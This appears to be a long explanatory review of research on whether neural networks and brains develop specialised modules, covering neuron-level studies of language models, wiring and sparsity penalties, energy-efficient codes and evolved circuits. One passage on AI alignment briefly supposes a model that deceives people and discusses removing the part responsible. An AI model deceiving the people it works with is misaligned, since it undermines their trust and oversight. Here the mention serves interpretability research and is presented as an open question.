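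The researchers used 46 tasks in four domains, each of which corresponds to a network of regions in the human brain. Language tasks correspond to the language network, which responds to sentences but not to arithmetic. Formal reasoning tasks (arithmetic, logic and computer code) correspond to the multiple-demand network, which is active during many kinds of difficult thinking. Social reasoning tasks correspond to the theory-of-mind network, and physical reasoning tasks to a network of their own.

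Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". A rubber duck dropped into a bath floats, but an iron chain dropped into a swimming pool sinks. Ali feels joyful if he has just won a competition and sad if he has just lost it. The analysis of each model included only tasks on which the model answered both questions correctly for at least 60% of pairs. Guessing would achieve this for 25% of pairs.

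### How attribution patching finds important neurons

The direct way to test a neuron is to run the model on one question, replace that neuron's activity with its activity on the other question, and see how the answer changes. This is called activation patching. Each of these models has between one and three million of the neurons that Han and colleagues examined, so testing them one at a time would take far too long. Attribution patching estimates the result for all of them at once:

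1. Run the model on "The keys on the table" and record every neuron's activity.
2. Run it on "The key on the table" and record every neuron's activity again.
3. Use backpropagation to calculate how much a small rise in each neuron's activity would strengthen the model's preference for "are" over "is".
4. Multiply the difference between the two activities by that slope.
5. Add up the results over all the pairs in the task.

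For a single pair, the score is

score = (z_original − z_alternative) × slope,

where z is the neuron's activity. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its slope is 0.2. Its score is 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A neuron that distinguishes "keys" from "key" just as well but has a slope of 0 scores 0, because it doesn't affect the verb. A neuron with a large slope also scores 0 if its activity is the same for both sentences, because it carries no information about the number of keys.

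The method is approximate because it treats each neuron's effect as linear. Han and colleagues also calculated the scores only at the last token before the answer, which leaves out neurons that contributed at earlier tokens.

For each task, they selected the neurons with the highest positive scores, up to 0.1% of all neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

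### Overlap and damage

Overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. If each set contains 2,000 neurons, two tasks share about 460 neurons within a domain and about 120 across domains. In every model, overlap was 3.5 to 5.9 times as high within domains as across them. When a clustering program sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains.

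The domains had mostly separate neurons, but these lay in the same middle and late layers. Language neurons were also common in the early layers. Han and colleagues suggest that the models first parse a sentence and then pass the result to neurons used for reasoning.

The researchers checked that the selected neurons affected performance by altering the top 0.1% for one task while the model did another. They gave each neuron the activity it would have had on the alternative version of the question. The accuracy losses in this table are in percentage points.

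| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

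The average loss of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for about two-thirds of the within-domain pairs. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average to about 19 points. Some of the formal tasks are also very similar, such as adding the same kinds of numbers in digits and in words. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between damage within and across domains was not statistically significant.

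Han and colleagues also tried larger lesions while one of the models generated an explanation of how heat ages a rubber band. When they silenced its main language neurons, the physics was correct but the text contained grammatical mistakes. Silencing its main physical-reasoning neurons instead left the sentences grammatical but led to wrong conclusions.

### Could the questions themselves explain the pattern?

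Questions about objects share vocabulary, as do questions about feelings, so tasks in one domain might use the same neurons only because their wording is similar. Han and colleagues tested this by applying the same analysis to GPT-2-small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The model answered both questions correctly in 77% of the language pairs but in fewer than 10% of the pairs in each reasoning domain, where it usually failed by giving the same answer to both.

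In GPT-2, overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, but only 1.6 times as high once the researchers left out the language tasks. The questions alone therefore don't produce the full pattern. The comparison can't show that a model needs modules to reason well, because GPT-2 is nearly 200 times smaller than the smallest of the other models and had far less training. The scores are also hard to interpret for tasks a model can't do.

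As a second check, the researchers compared the tasks by the meaning of their questions. Groups based on the best of four measures of meaning matched the domains about half as well as groups based on neurons (0.39 compared with 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance). Tasks in the same domain still overlapped more than other tasks after the researchers controlled for similarity of meaning, although the effect was much smaller with the best measure than with the cruder ones. Meaning therefore probably explains a substantial part of the pattern, but not all of it.

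### How deep the division goes

The result depends strongly on how many neurons count as important. The overlaps in the table below are averages over all six models, while the accuracy losses come from one of them, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Neurons selected for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
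| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Han and colleagues explain that wider selections include less specialised neurons, and that large sets overlap more by chance. But two random sets, each containing 5% of the neurons, would overlap by only about 3%, well below the 10.2% they found between domains. Even at the 0.1% threshold, two random sets of 2,000 out of two million neurons would share about two, whereas tasks in different domains share about 120.

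Altering the top 5% of neurons for a task lowered accuracy in other domains by 17 points, which is too much for these larger sets to count as modules. The models seem to have small groups of specialised neurons among neurons that many tasks share.

The size of the losses also depends on how the researchers altered the neurons. The replacement activity came from a question with a different answer, so it pushed the model towards a mistake. In Qwen2.5-32B, this method reduced accuracy on formal reasoning by 32.9 points. Setting the same neurons to their average activity, which removes information without misleading the model, reduced it by only 8.0 points. For physical reasoning, the loss fell from 14.9 points to 1.8. The losses still differed between domains, but the model largely worked without these neurons, presumably because others carried much of the same information, although a lesion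 of 0.1% is also very small.

### Other searches for brain-like networks

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for specialised units in 18 language models. They adapted the localiser scans neuroscientists use to find brain regions such as the fusiform face area. To find language units, they compared each unit's activity on sentences with its activity on lists of non-words. Silencing the units that responded most selectively to sentences impaired the models' language more than silencing the same number of other units.

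The results for reasoning were mixed. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) explains that a localiser for the theory-of-mind network compares stories about a person with a false belief to stories about a picture containing false information. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep track of something false, but only the first involves a mind. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) used localisers of this kind on 16 models and found that silencing the least active units sometimes impaired performance more than silencing the selected ones.

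A localiser finds units that are more active in one condition, whereas attribution patching finds units whose activity should affect the answer. This difference may be why Han and colleagues found a clearer division.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for circuits instead of individual neurons. A circuit is a small part of a model, usually no more than 5%, that can still do a task when activity in the rest of the model is corrupted. They compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks tested formal competence (getting the form of language right), and five tested functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or understand people).

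Formal and functional circuits overlapped little, as expected if they belonged to separate systems. But the circuits for different formal tasks also overlapped little, whereas the brain's language network responds to both grammar and word meaning. Hanna and colleagues therefore found no single language system of the kind neuroscientists describe.

They did find some separation when they tested whether a circuit for one task could do another. Both formal and functional circuits did better on other tasks of their own type than on tasks of the other type. A circuit can do another circuit's task even if the two have few parts in common, perhaps because the few shared parts matter most or because different parts do similar work.

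Han and colleagues' choice of tasks may partly explain why they found more overlap among language tasks than these results show. Four of their eight language tasks test agreement between a noun and a verb or between a noun and a word such as "this". *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that language models use the same units for different kinds of agreement. More varied tasks might show less overlap.

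### Energy or interference?

One theory is that brains specialise to save energy, because activating a small group of neurons for each task uses less energy than activating many. Han and colleagues point out that language models aren't under pressure to save energy. A model's training objective doesn't penalise the number of active neurons, and running the model uses about the same energy however many are active. If specialised neurons appear in language models anyway, saving energy can't be necessary for specialisation.

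That conclusion is sound but limited. It concerns the energy used by activity and does not rule out energy as a cause of specialisation in brains, since different causes can have the same effect. It also covers which neurons do a job but not where they are. The specialised neurons for all four domains are scattered through the same layers, whereas the brain's networks consist of patches of neighbouring cells. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model that developed contiguous regions, including regions for language and difficult reasoning and a weaker one for theory of mind. However, the model's training included an extra objective that arranged units on a map.

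Language models may also face a different constraint. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so acts much like a penalty on large weights. Penalising weights alone did not produce modules in Qian and colleagues' network, so weight decay is unlikely to fully explain modules in language models. Comparing large models trained with and without it would test its effect more directly.

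Han and colleagues instead propose interference as the cause. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may require grammar, deduction, an understanding of people's motives and a sense of whether a bullet could have come through a window. If the same neurons represented all of this, the signals could become confused. During training, a change that improved one kind of reasoning could also damage another. Separate groups of neurons would reduce both problems, and Han and colleagues suggest that the pressure to reduce interference may be enough on its own to produce modules.

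They did not test this proposal by varying the amount of interference, and other explanations are possible, including the races between pathways described in the previous section. Béna and Goodman found that specialisation in their small networks emerged mainly when resources were very limited, and only when the environment had meaningfully separable features. Language models may meet both conditions, since they have to store an enormous amount of information and text about arithmetic differs greatly from text about feelings. One could distinguish these explanations by training models of different sizes on the same text, or by measuring how often training on two domains pushes the same weights in opposite directions.

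### Is this compatible with the 2021 theorems?

Agarwala and colleagues proved that interference does not fundamentally prevent one wide network from learning a broad range of clearly marked tasks together. Han and colleagues argue that interference causes networks to specialise. These claims would conflict only if a network could not learn its tasks without specialising, which neither study shows. Interference can favour one solution over another during training without making learning impractical.

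The language models support part of the 2021 claim, since each is a monolithic network that learned to do most of the 46 tasks well. The models also specialised. The theorems are consistent with this but do not predict it, because they assume that hidden features barely change.

Han and colleagues describe interference as a central obstacle to learning, which sounds closer to the learnability explanation. But the older research they cite for this is about catastrophic forgetting, which is less of a problem for language models because they learn mainly from mixed text. Their argument about confused signals is less affected, because text often calls for several abilities at once, while the theorems assume one task at a time.

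### Did brains and models specialise independently?

Han and colleagues compare their result to convergent evolution. Bats and whales evolved echolocation independently, which suggests it is a good solution to a shared problem. If brains and language models also became modular independently, modularity might be a general principle of intelligent systems.

But language models learn from text that people wrote. Programmers, mathematicians and novelists write different kinds of documents with different vocabularies, and these differences reflect how people divide up knowledge and perhaps how their brains work. A model could learn human categories from this text. That would still be an interesting result about learning, but it would be weaker evidence for a general principle than similar divisions that arose independently in brains and models. Dobs and colleagues' vision network did not learn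 from human writing, although people chose its tasks and categories.

The choice of tasks also favoured a match with the brain. Han and colleagues began with four known brain networks, chose tasks for each and set the clustering program to find four groups. They acknowledge that many of these tasks have not been tested in brain scanners, so some may not activate the expected network. A stronger test would first group a wide range of tasks by the model neurons they use, then use brain imaging to check whether people's brains divide the tasks the same way.

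### Mixture-of-experts models

Some language models have built-in divisions. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The design descends from the gated experts of 1991, but it is now used mainly for efficiency, because only part of the model has to run for each token.

Separate experts don't necessarily each handle a subject such as arithmetic or social reasoning. The router chooses experts for each token separately, and developers often add a term to the training objective that spreads the work evenly. Han and colleagues' findings don't show how these experts divide their work, because none of their six models has routed experts. They do cite a 2026 study in which AlKhamissi and others trained experts to specialise as brain networks do. The study found that the models reasoned as well as before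 and were easier to interpret and steer. Brain-like specialisation is therefore possible in these models without an obvious loss of ability, but here the researchers deliberately induced it.

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to ensure that AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how useful modules that emerge in training would be. Some argue that people could learn to understand a network as neuroscientists understand a brain, by finding out which parts do which jobs. They might then remove a part responsible for deception, for example, without having to read the network's individual thoughts, and retrain the rest to recover any useful abilities lost with it. Others doubt that brains are the best guide, because researchers can inspect every weight in an artificial network and many of its units respond to several unrelated things. Han and colleagues' results give some support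 to both sides. Altering a tiny set of neurons affected mainly one kind of ability, but altering 5% of neurons considerably damaged other abilities too. None of their tasks measured whether a model deceives people, so it remains unknown whether deception would have its own neurons.

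## Do the costs of wiring, connections and activity produce modules?

Han and colleagues found specialised neurons in language models that were not trained to save energy, but those neurons were scattered through the same layers. A brain's use of resources depends on the length of its fibres, the number and strength of its synapses, and the activity of its neurons. Researchers have penalised each of these in artificial networks. A penalty on length mostly affects where specialised units lie, while penalties on connections and activity can affect whether units specialise.

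### A bias toward short connections

The gated experts of 1991 could divide a problem because their designers had supplied separate networks. Jacobs and Jordan (1992), in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, looked for modules that could arise without this built-in separation. Some evidence suggested that newborns' brains are less modular than adults', so part of the adult organisation might develop after birth. Jacobs and Jordan trained simulated networks with a bias toward short connections. These networks tended to break tasks into subtasks, and groups of recurrent units came to work independently. Each unit exchanged signals mainly with nearby units, and the layout resembled the maps in the brain's sensory areas, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points on the skin or retina.

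Keeping connections short favours separate parts when the outputs for different tasks are far apart. Suppose the outputs for task A lie on the left edge of a sheet 10 mm wide and the outputs for task B on the right edge. A hidden unit that feeds both needs 10 mm of outgoing fibre wherever it lies between them. Two single-task units, each 1 mm from its own outputs, need only 2 mm in total. But if both sets of outputs were on the left edge, a shared unit 1 mm from each would also need only 2 mm, so splitting the work would save no fibre.

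Bullinaria describes simulations, done with Bowers, in which networks grew their own connections. No modules appeared until the program limited the length of connections and placed the outputs for the two tasks far enough apart.

### Growing a brain on a grid

Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, tested a length cost on the 20 tasks that Yang and co-workers had used. They placed 400 recurrent units on a 20 by 20 grid and trained the network to reduce

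prediction error + λ × (Σ|w| + A × Σ d|w|).

The first sum is the total size of all the weights and biases. The second covers only the connections between recurrent units, and multiplies the size of each by d, the distance it spans. λ scales the whole penalty, and A sets how much of it depends on distance. If A is 1 and we measure distance in grid widths, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.55 to the penalty when it spans a tenth of the grid and 1.0 when it spans the full width (before multiplying by λ).

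Gradient descent can adjust weights but can't move units. A network that already performs well with long connections could get stuck with them, because every small change would make it worse. To avoid this, the program also swapped pairs of units whenever doing so lowered the cost.

After training, only about 100 units still mattered for the tasks, and they lay near the middle of the grid. Units with similar roles formed patches. Connections generally weakened with distance, although some fairly strong ones spanned about 0.6 of the grid, probably because they linked different patches.

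A penalty on weights alone doesn't produce patches, because it doesn't depend on where the units are. If we swap the positions of two hidden units and keep all their connections attached, the network's outputs and the total size of its weights stay the same. Every arrangement of the 400 units therefore has the same penalty, and almost all of them scatter units with similar roles across the grid.

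Liu, Khona and colleagues checked this by comparing each trained network to 10,000 copies with the important units shuffled. They measured how compact the functional clusters were, and how many units had no member of their own cluster among their eight neighbours. Networks trained with the distance penalty were significantly more clustered in space than their shuffled copies, while networks trained with no penalty, or with only the penalty on weights, were no more clustered than theirs.

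The length cost did not make the networks perform worse. On the grid, it gave a better balance between accuracy and sparse wiring than the weight penalty alone, and when the units lay along a line, the two penalties did about equally well. A network can solve the original 20 tasks with recurrent units that connect only to themselves, so Liu, Khona and colleagues repeated the experiment on 84 tasks that require connections between units. They again placed the units along a line and found similar clustering.

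Yang and co-workers had already found functional clusters on the 20 tasks without any length cost. The distance penalty therefore explains why similar units became neighbours, but not why they became similar. Swapping units' positions also helped bring similar units together, but neurons in an adult brain can't trade places. A brain would have to achieve the same layout through growth, or by changing what neurons do without moving them.

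### Fewer and smaller connections

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, penalised connections regardless of length. Their network received two strings of seven bits, a and b, and had to compute five things at once:

a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b).

Each task had its own outputs, but all five shared three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units. The fifth task can be built from the others, so the network could reuse parts.

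To find out what each weight did, the researchers set it to zero and measured the average squared change in the outputs for each task. They then extracted a subnetwork for every task:

1. In each layer of connections, select the quarter of weights with the largest effects on the task.
2. Drop any selected weight whose effect is practically zero.
3. Silence all the other weights together and test what remains on all five tasks.

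Without a penalty, the subnetworks contained nearly a quarter of the weights but did their own tasks imperfectly. A penalty of strength 1 made them much more accurate at about the same size. At strength 5, they were far smaller, because most weights no longer had a measurable effect, and they did their own tasks nearly as well as the full network.

The subnetworks did worse on the other four tasks, but this is weaker evidence of specialisation than it may seem. Weights that lead to the outputs for ab have no effect on the outputs for a + b, so the procedure removes them from the subnetwork for a + b. Removing these weights would ruin multiplication even if the two tasks shared every hidden unit.

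A second measurement avoids this problem because it covers only the weights leading into the hidden layers, which could serve all five tasks. It scores a weight higher when its influence is concentrated on fewer tasks. At the deepest hidden layer, the median score after training was 0.28 without a penalty, 0.48 at penalty strength 1, 0.88 at strength 5 and 0.87 at strength 10. Weights at the first hidden layer remained much less specialised at every strength. The network seems to have shared its early processing across tasks and separated them in later layers, as Dobs and colleagues' vision network did with faces and objects.

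The form of the penalty mattered as well as its strength. The researchers compared penalties on |w| raised to the power 0.5, 1 or 2. Suppose a network can do a job with one weight of 1 or with two weights of 0.5:

| Penalty on each weight | One weight of 1 | Two weights of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of size | 1 | 1.41 |
| Size | 1 | 1 |
| Square of size | 1 | 0.5 |

The squared penalty favours spreading the work over more connections. It also puts little pressure on small weights, because its slope at a weight of 0.01 is 0.02, whereas a penalty on absolute size has a slope of 1 however small the weight is. The other two penalties can therefore remove weak connections that a squared penalty would leave. In the experiment, the squared penalty produced larger, less accurate subnetworks and less specialisation in the deeper layers. This fits Qian and colleagues' finding that penalising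 squared weights alone did not produce modules.

Shi, Ouyang and Qian also tested whether the parts could be reused. They fed *a* and the output of the addition subnetwork into the multiplication subnetwork, which gave *a*(*a* + *b*) without further training. At penalty strengths of 5 and 10, the combination did the fifth task at least as well as the full network. It also worked fairly well with no penalty, but with much larger subnetworks, so the penalty made the parts more compact but wasn't needed for reuse. The researchers did the routing themselves, a step that Csordás and colleagues thought was hard for ordinary networks to learn.

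The experiment covered a narrow range of tasks, although similar subnetworks appeared with logical rules and pictures of digits, and in a small transformer (the type of network behind language models). All the tasks had separate outputs, which gave the penalty a natural place to divide the network. Shi, Ouyang and Qian leave open whether similar parts would appear when nobody has defined the tasks in advance.

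### Less active neurons

Firing uses energy, and a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) works out when these two facts mean that neurons use less energy if each represents a single variable.

Suppose a brain has to represent two variables, s₁ and s₂, using two neurons. It could give each variable its own neuron:

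z₁ = s₁ + b, z₂ = s₂ + b.

Or both neurons could respond to both variables:

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 + b, z₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 + b.

Here z is a neuron's activity and b is the background activity that keeps z from going below zero. Other neurons can recover both variables from either code. Dividing by √2 keeps the total squared weight the same, so the codes differ only in the energy they use for activity, measured in the theory as the average of z².

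One simple dataset has four equally common pairs of values, which form the corners of a square: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). With separate neurons, b has to be 1. Each neuron's activity is then 0 half the time and 2 half the time, so its average squared activity is 2, and the total for both is 4. With mixed neurons, s₁ + s₂ can be as low as −2, so b has to be √2. The first neuron's activity is 0 for one pair, √2 for two pairs and 2√2 for the other, so its average squared activity is (0 + 2 + 2 + 8)/4 = 3. The second neuron's average is the same, so the total is 6, which is higher than with separate neurons.

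If the four pairs form a diamond, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), separate neurons still need a background of 1, and their total is 3. But the two variables never reach their lowest values together, so the mixed neurons need a background of only 1/√2. Each mixed neuron has an activity of 0 half the time and √2 half the time, so their total is 2.

| Dataset | Energy with separate neurons | Energy with mixed neurons | Cheaper code |
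|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | 6 | Separate |
| Diamond | 3 | 2 | Mixed |

Which combinations occur matters more than how often they occur. If s₁ and s₂ were equal 90% of the time in the square dataset, they would be strongly correlated, but the totals would still be 4 and 6. Earlier theory had shown only that statistically independent variables should separate.

Real data seldom form a perfect square or diamond, so Dorrell and colleagues derived an exact test for simple linear codes like these. The test uses an ellipse calculated from each variable's lowest value and the correlations between variables. If the ellipse fits inside the outline of the data, the most efficient code keeps the variables separate. Otherwise, it mixes them at least partly. In both examples the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square but not the diamond. A dataset can therefore lose a little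 of its corners and still be coded most efficiently by separate neurons. In one simulation, removing a single data point changed the most efficient code from separate to mixed.

The exact test doesn't cover networks with nonlinear units, but the same pattern appeared in several of them. One network was given images with a single bright pixel and trained to output which of nine regions the pixel was in ("where") and its position within that region ("what"). The hidden units specialised in one variable or the other when activity and weights were penalised and activity couldn't be negative, but not without these constraints. Specialisation declined sharply when the researchers removed combinations of extreme "what" and "where" values, but not when they removed those along the diagonal.

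### Rewards and grid cells

Dorrell and colleagues used the theory to explain two experiments that seemed to conflict. Both recorded grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. In 2019, Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the grid pattern but the cells still represented only location. Boccara and colleagues found that year that the pattern shifted towards the rewards, so the cells represented a mixture of location and reward.

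The experiments differed in where rewards could appear. Butler's animals alternated between searching for randomly placed rewards and visiting particular rewarded places. Rewards were more common in some places, but every combination of animal and reward positions was possible. In Boccara's experiment, the possible reward locations stayed fixed for the day, so many combinations never occurred.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained linear recurrent networks to report their own position and their displacement from a reward. The reward was at one of two fixed locations in some rooms and at a random location in others. The networks kept separate units for position and reward as long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards. When every room used the fixed locations, individual units came to represent both position and reward.

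The match is encouraging, but the researchers knew the results of both animal experiments before they built the networks. They also did not reanalyse the recordings. The two experiments may have differed in other ways that affected the cells. A stronger test would change only the range of reward locations in the same animals and check whether their cells switch between separate and mixed codes.

The theory also assumes that a network must represent every case perfectly, so a rare combination has as much influence as a common one. When the researchers allowed some error, networks ignored very rare combinations. An animal that found a reward in an unusual place only once would probably not reorganise its neurons because of it.

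Some apparent mixed selectivity could also come from variables that experimenters overlook. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit came to represent just one object. But an experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would think the third object's units responded to a mixture of those two.

### Two modules that don't divide the work

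Penalising connections can make wiring sparser and more modular, but the parts don't always specialise. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) found that in recurrent networks trained with constraints modelled on the cortex, sparse, structured wiring and modular organisation are related but distinct outcomes.

To study the link between wiring and function, Béna and Goodman built a network from two densely connected modules of 25 recurrent units each. Each module received an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were even or both were odd, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could recognise its own digit and signal to the other whether that digit was odd, so one bit in each direction would be enough.

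The researchers varied p, the fraction of the possible connections between the modules that existed. A standard measure of structural modularity for this design is

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p).

It ranges from 0 when every possible link exists to 0.5 when there are none. With 25 units per module, there are 625 possible links in each direction:

| Links in each direction | Q |
|---|---|
| 625 | 0 |
| 312 | 0.17 |
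| 62 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

They measured specialisation in three ways. In probing, they froze the trained network, then trained a separate small network to identify each digit from one module's activity. In ablation, they trained a small network to identify the digits from both modules together, then silenced one module and measured the loss. In the correlation test, they kept one digit the same, varied the other, and measured how much a module's activity changed. A fully specialised module would reveal only its own digit, be needed only for that digit, and respond only to changes in it.

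By all three measures, specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4, and it rose steeply only as Q approached its maximum. Cutting the links from 62 to one greatly reduces how much information the modules can share but hardly changes Q.

An earlier version of the study, Béna and Goodman's *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), used modules of 100 units and a partly different set of three measures. On two of them, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible links between modules remained. On the third, which was based on masks like those of Csordás and colleagues, it rose more gradually.

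When each module received only one digit, the number of links between modules affected specialisation most, because a module could get information about the other digit only through those links. When both modules received both digits, the number of units mattered most. The modules then specialised, though less strongly, once each was too small to recognise both digits alone.

When the two digits were usually the same, the modules did not specialise. This appears to conflict with Dorrell and colleagues' theory, in which correlated variables can still separate if all their combinations occur. But Béna and Goodman did not penalise activity, and their measures may have understated specialisation. If the digits are usually equal, a module that recognises only its own digit also provides a good guess at the other. Dorrell and colleagues used a measure that corrects for this.

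Specialisation even changed while the network processed a single pair of images. With many links between the modules, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to exchange signals. When the images were noisy, it kept falling as the exchange continued. A recording made early in a trial could therefore show specialised regions where a later one showed mixed activity.

Fewer links don't always produce more specialisation. *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions* reports that some recurrent networks solved the whole task within one module when the rules about which units could communicate across modules were too strict. This was less likely in Béna and Goodman's main design, because each module saw only one of the two digits.

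Tasks that are easy to separate aren't enough to produce modules either. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, networks that had to hold two independent items in memory developed mixed selectivity. This changed when the researchers added an objective that reduced the information shared between two groups of units. The groups separated in function before structure, so modular wiring may sometimes follow specialisation rather than cause it.

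Modular wiring can also accompany a division of labour, but one has to test for it. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* trained recurrent networks to recognise human activities such as walking and falling. The networks formed four structural modules when trained with a wiring cost and none without it. Removing a module impaired recognition of some activities more than others, depending on the module, and sometimes improved performance.

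### Unequal regions and the cost of using them

Brain regions differ in size, cell type and connections, and these differences might determine which region does what. In *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025) tested this with a small mixture-of-experts model that learned 82 tasks. Each of its three layers contained an expert with 16 recurrent units, another with 32, and a shortcut that passed the signal on unchanged. A router set how much each contributed at every moment.

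They defined the complexity of a pathway as

Σ wⱼsⱼ²,

averaged over the time a task takes, where wⱼ is the share of the work that the router gives to expert j and sⱼ is the number of units in that expert. In a single layer, sending everything to the small expert scores 256 and sending everything to the large one scores 1,024. The shortcut costs nothing.

If the sizes of the experts determined their roles, separate training runs should lead to similar pathways for the same task. The researchers trained 20 models in each condition and correlated the complexity of their pathways across the 82 tasks. (A correlation of 1 would mean that models agreed fully on which tasks needed more complex pathways.)

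| Training | Average correlation between models |
|---|---|
| Experts of different sizes, no routing cost | 0.03 |
| Fixed cost for complex pathways | 0.15 |
| Cost that falls when a task's error is high | 0.71 |

Differences between experts alone did almost nothing to produce consistent pathways, and adding a fixed penalty helped only a little. The most successful version divided each pathway's penalty by the task error, so the penalty for using a large expert was small while the model performed badly and grew as it improved.

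Consistent pathways were still not self-contained. When Cook and colleagues blocked every expert that contributed less than 2.5% of a layer's output, the accuracy of a model trained in the ordinary way fell from 98% to about 16%. They then disabled some low-contribution experts at random during training, so that models could not rely on them. After this training, blocking the minor experts reduced accuracy only from about 86% to about 75%, but the intact models were less accurate than the one trained in the ordinary way.

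The models resembled brains in several ways. They used larger experts for harder tasks, and removing the largest expert in each layer impaired hard tasks much more than easy ones, as damage to the brain's multiple-demand network does. They also shifted hard tasks to more complex pathways early in training, then gradually back to simpler ones. Animals likewise seem to need the cortex to learn some skills that they can later perform without it.

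Part of this resemblance follows from the training objective. It penalised the use of large experts lightly when the error was high and heavily when it was low, which would push hard tasks towards large experts at first and smaller ones later. The experiment shows that a penalty like this is enough to produce the pattern, but not that brains have such a penalty. It also doesn't explain how separate regions arise, because the designers supplied them.

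### Location and existence

We can distinguish the causes of modules from the causes of their layout by removing a cost and seeing what remains. Without a length cost, networks trained on the 20 tasks still form functional clusters, but the clusters are spatially scattered. In Shi, Ouyang and Qian's network, removing the penalty on connections removed most of the specialisation in the deepest hidden layer, and Dorrell and colleagues' "what" and "where" units stopped specialising without the constraints on activity and weights. The costs on connections, activity and weights therefore help explain why those networks had specialised units, but not where the units should lie. They aren't necessary in general, since Yang and co-workers' networks specialised without them.

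A length cost can also help create modules when the inputs or outputs for different tasks are far apart, as in Jacobs and Jordan's account. This is often true in brains, because the eyes, ears and muscles connect to different places. A length cost explains separate face and object regions less well, because they share an input. It could keep face cells together once they had begun to work together, but something else would have to start the division.

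Wiring length seems to explain much of the layout of real brains, but not all of it. *The Wiring Economy Principle* reports that human brains use far less wiring than almost any comparable random network. But computer algorithms found networks that use even less, mainly by replacing links between the hemispheres with links to structures below the cortex. Signals in these networks had to take much longer routes, so brains appear to use the extra wiring for fast communication.

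*Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes* made a similar comparison using maps of connections in mice and flies. Artificial networks with the lowest possible wiring cost reproduced the brains' modules fairly well, with a similarity of 0.68 for the mouse and 0.62 for the fly, where 1 is a perfect match. The study's benchmark models, which were not built to minimise wiring cost, scored 0.84 for both. The lowest-cost networks reproduced outlying modules best, such as the mouse's cerebellum and the fly's visual system, and did worst on closely intertwined central modules, such as the mouse's hippocampal and olfactory ones.

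Even a perfect match would not show that the modules arose to save wire. Bullinaria points out that a physical structure may have emerged because it is an efficient way to build the best network, or other factors may have fixed the structure and the network is the best one possible within it. The same doubt applies to the limit on connections in his own simulations.

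## Do evolution and development build modules before learning?

The penalties described in the previous section mostly applied during training. Natural selection can apply similar penalties over many generations, and growth can divide a brain into parts before the animal has learned anything. Either process could give a newborn some of the divisions that it would otherwise need a lot of data to learn.

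### Goals that share sub-goals

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modules evolve because environments change in modular ways. An animal in a new habitat still has to see, move and digest, but it has to combine these abilities differently. Kashtan and Alon simulated such changes with small logic circuits that evolved by mutation and selection and learned nothing during their lifetimes. The goal switched every 20 generations between

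G₁ = (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

and

G₂ = (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w).

Every input is 0 or 1, and XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. If x = 1, y = 0, z = 1 and w = 1, then x and y differ but z and w don't, so G₁ is 0 and G₂ is 1. Both goals use the same two XOR sub-goals and differ only in how they combine them.

Suppose one circuit computes each XOR in a separate part and then joins the results with an AND. When the goal changes to G₂, the circuit only has to replace the AND with an OR. Another circuit might compute G₁ with four detectors, one for each input pattern that gives 1. Each detector depends on all four inputs, so this circuit has no separate parts. G₂ is 1 for 12 patterns, so the circuit would need eight more detectors. Both circuits compute G₁ perfectly, so selection for G₁ alone would not favour either. Once the goals alternate, the descendants of the modular circuit recover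 much sooner after each switch.

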